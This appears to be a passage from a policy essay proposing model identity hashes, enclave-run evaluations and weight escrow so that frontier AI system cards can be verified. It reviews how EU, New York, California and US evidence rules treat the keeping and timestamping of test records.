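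Tang compares AI models with commercial operating systems, which now normally come with a hash of every component, so that anyone can check whether two copies are the same. Frontier models have no such identity. A company can change the model behind a name like "Model 4.5" overnight, and a customer who reads its system card can't confirm that the tests were on the same system or that the transcripts are complete. The proposal has three steps:

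1. The developer includes a hash in the name of each version it deploys, and runs the model deterministically so that others can replay its answers.
2. It runs the tests for the system card in an enclave, which records the complete transcripts, digests of the inputs and an attestation.
3. It places an exact copy of the deployed system in escrow, meaning that a third party holds it until a time or condition set in advance. Anyone can then check the hash and the transcripts.

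One possible condition for releasing the escrowed model is that public models already surpass it on every risk the developer tracks. Before release, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the committed model produced particular answers.

The first step does little without the other two. A customer sees the hash but not the weights, so a developer could change the model and keep the old hash. The escrowed copy makes this risky, because someone will eventually be able to rerun old prompts on it and find that the answers don't match. The hash would also have to cover the system prompt and any filters, and the developer should salt it and put the salt in escrow too.

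The condition for release is probably the hardest part to agree on. A fixed date is simple, but the weights might still be dangerous on that date. If the condition is that public models have become as capable as the escrowed one, somebody has to judge whether they have, and the developer has a commercial reason to say no. The escrow agreement should name an independent judge.

Most of the parts exist, though not at the scale that Tang's proposal needs:

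| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity hash | Free software for hashing and signing models | A frontier developer that publishes one for every deployed version |
| Deterministic replay | Working code, with about 34% overhead | Routine use in large commercial services |
| Tests in an enclave | The double-blind pilot with a small Google model | An enclave system across the many chips that large models need |
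| Escrow | Companies that hold source code for software customers | A holder that developers trust with frontier weights |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | FlashProve, for short stretches of text | Affordable proofs for long transcripts |

A developer could adopt the first part immediately. It could also publish a timestamped, salted digest of its current weights in its next system card and leave the enclave and the escrow for later. The digest would establish which model the developer had committed to, but not whether the test was run on that model.

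### What developers have to keep

Rules for frontier developers in the EU, California and New York all require some information about tests, but none requires a hash or timestamp on the transcripts.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most demanding of the three. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its transparency chapter requires them to keep a model's documentation until ten years after release and to protect it from "unintended alterations". That phrase covers a disk error and probably an intruder, but it hardly covers a developer that changes a file on purpose. The documentation form mentions a hash as possible evidence of a model's authenticity if the company distributes the files. For a model that customers can reach only over the internet, a web address is enough, though it does not identify the weights.

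The code's safety chapter applies to the models with the most serious risks. Developers must keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. They also send it a report with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. For the cyber test, that could mean five of the 2,000 transcripts. If the developer had scored 20 of the 2,000 wrongly, the sample would include at least one of those about 5% of the time. The developer draws the sample, and the code does not require it to commit to the transcripts first. Publishing a root before using a randomness beacon to draw the sample would fix that at almost no cost.

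New York nearly had a stronger rule. The governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* describes a duty to keep testing records for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. Under that duty, the developer of the cyber test would have had to keep its records for eight years if it had used its model for three.

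The amendment replaced that text. Under the new version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* shows that they must then keep the unredacted information for five years. If the developer publishes the 31% but redacts the names of the flaws that the model exploited, it must keep those names. This duty does not seem to cover the transcripts, because they were never in the published document, and it does not require developers to protect the information they keep against alteration.

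New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A developer that changed 120 passes to fails and published the lower pass rate could break the law, but the attorney general would struggle to prove it if the developer had deleted the original transcripts. The act has a section on rulemaking, so New York might still require developers to keep them.

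The amendment brought New York closer to California's SB 53, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same five-year rule for redacted information and also lacks protection against alteration. Illinois's SB 315 differs by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An auditor may arrive many months after a test and will depend on the records the developer has kept, so audits could give developers a reason to timestamp those records even where no law requires it.

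### What hashes and timestamps are worth in court

In the EU, "qualified" timestamps have the most legal weight. They must come from a provider that a national supervisor has approved and meet certain technical requirements. Under Article 41 of the eIDAS regulation, courts presume that a qualified timestamp shows the right date and time and that the data it covers has not changed. Anyone who disputes this has to prove otherwise, for example by showing that someone could forge the provider's signatures at the time. A court can't reject other timestamps, such as Bitcoin timestamps, merely because they are electronic or unqualified, but the developer would have to persuade it that they are reliable. A 2024 amendment created a similar presumption for the order and integrity of entries in qualified electronic ledgers.

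In US federal courts, the side that presents a file must first show that it is authentic, meaning that it is what that side says it is. This used to require a witness in many cases. Since 2017, two rules of evidence have allowed a written certification from a qualified person instead, provided the other side gets notice and a chance to challenge it:

- Rule 902(13) covers records generated by a system that produces accurate results. The token from a timestamp authority could qualify, as could a log written by the harness.
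- Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. A technician usually hashes the original and the copy and certifies that the two digests match.

A certification under Rule 902(14) can show that a copy matches the file as it was when copied, but not that the file was unchanged before then. Suppose a developer timestamps a transcript in 2026 and rewrites it in 2027, and a technician copies the developer's server for a court in 2029. The digests of the server's file and the copy will match, and the certification will be correct. To reveal the change, a verifier would need the digest from 2026. They could present the original timestamp token, with a certification under Rule 902(13), and show that the file no longer matches it.

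Neither rule establishes that a record's contents are true or guarantees that a court will admit it. Under the official notes to the rules, a certification establishes only authenticity, so the other side can still object that a record is irrelevant or hearsay. A Vermont law presumes that blockchain records are authentic but expressly excludes the truth of their contents from that presumption. The EU's presumption covers only the date and the integrity of the data. If a developer invented 2,000 transcripts and bought a qualified timestamp for them, a European court would presume that the date was right and that nobody had altered the transcripts since.
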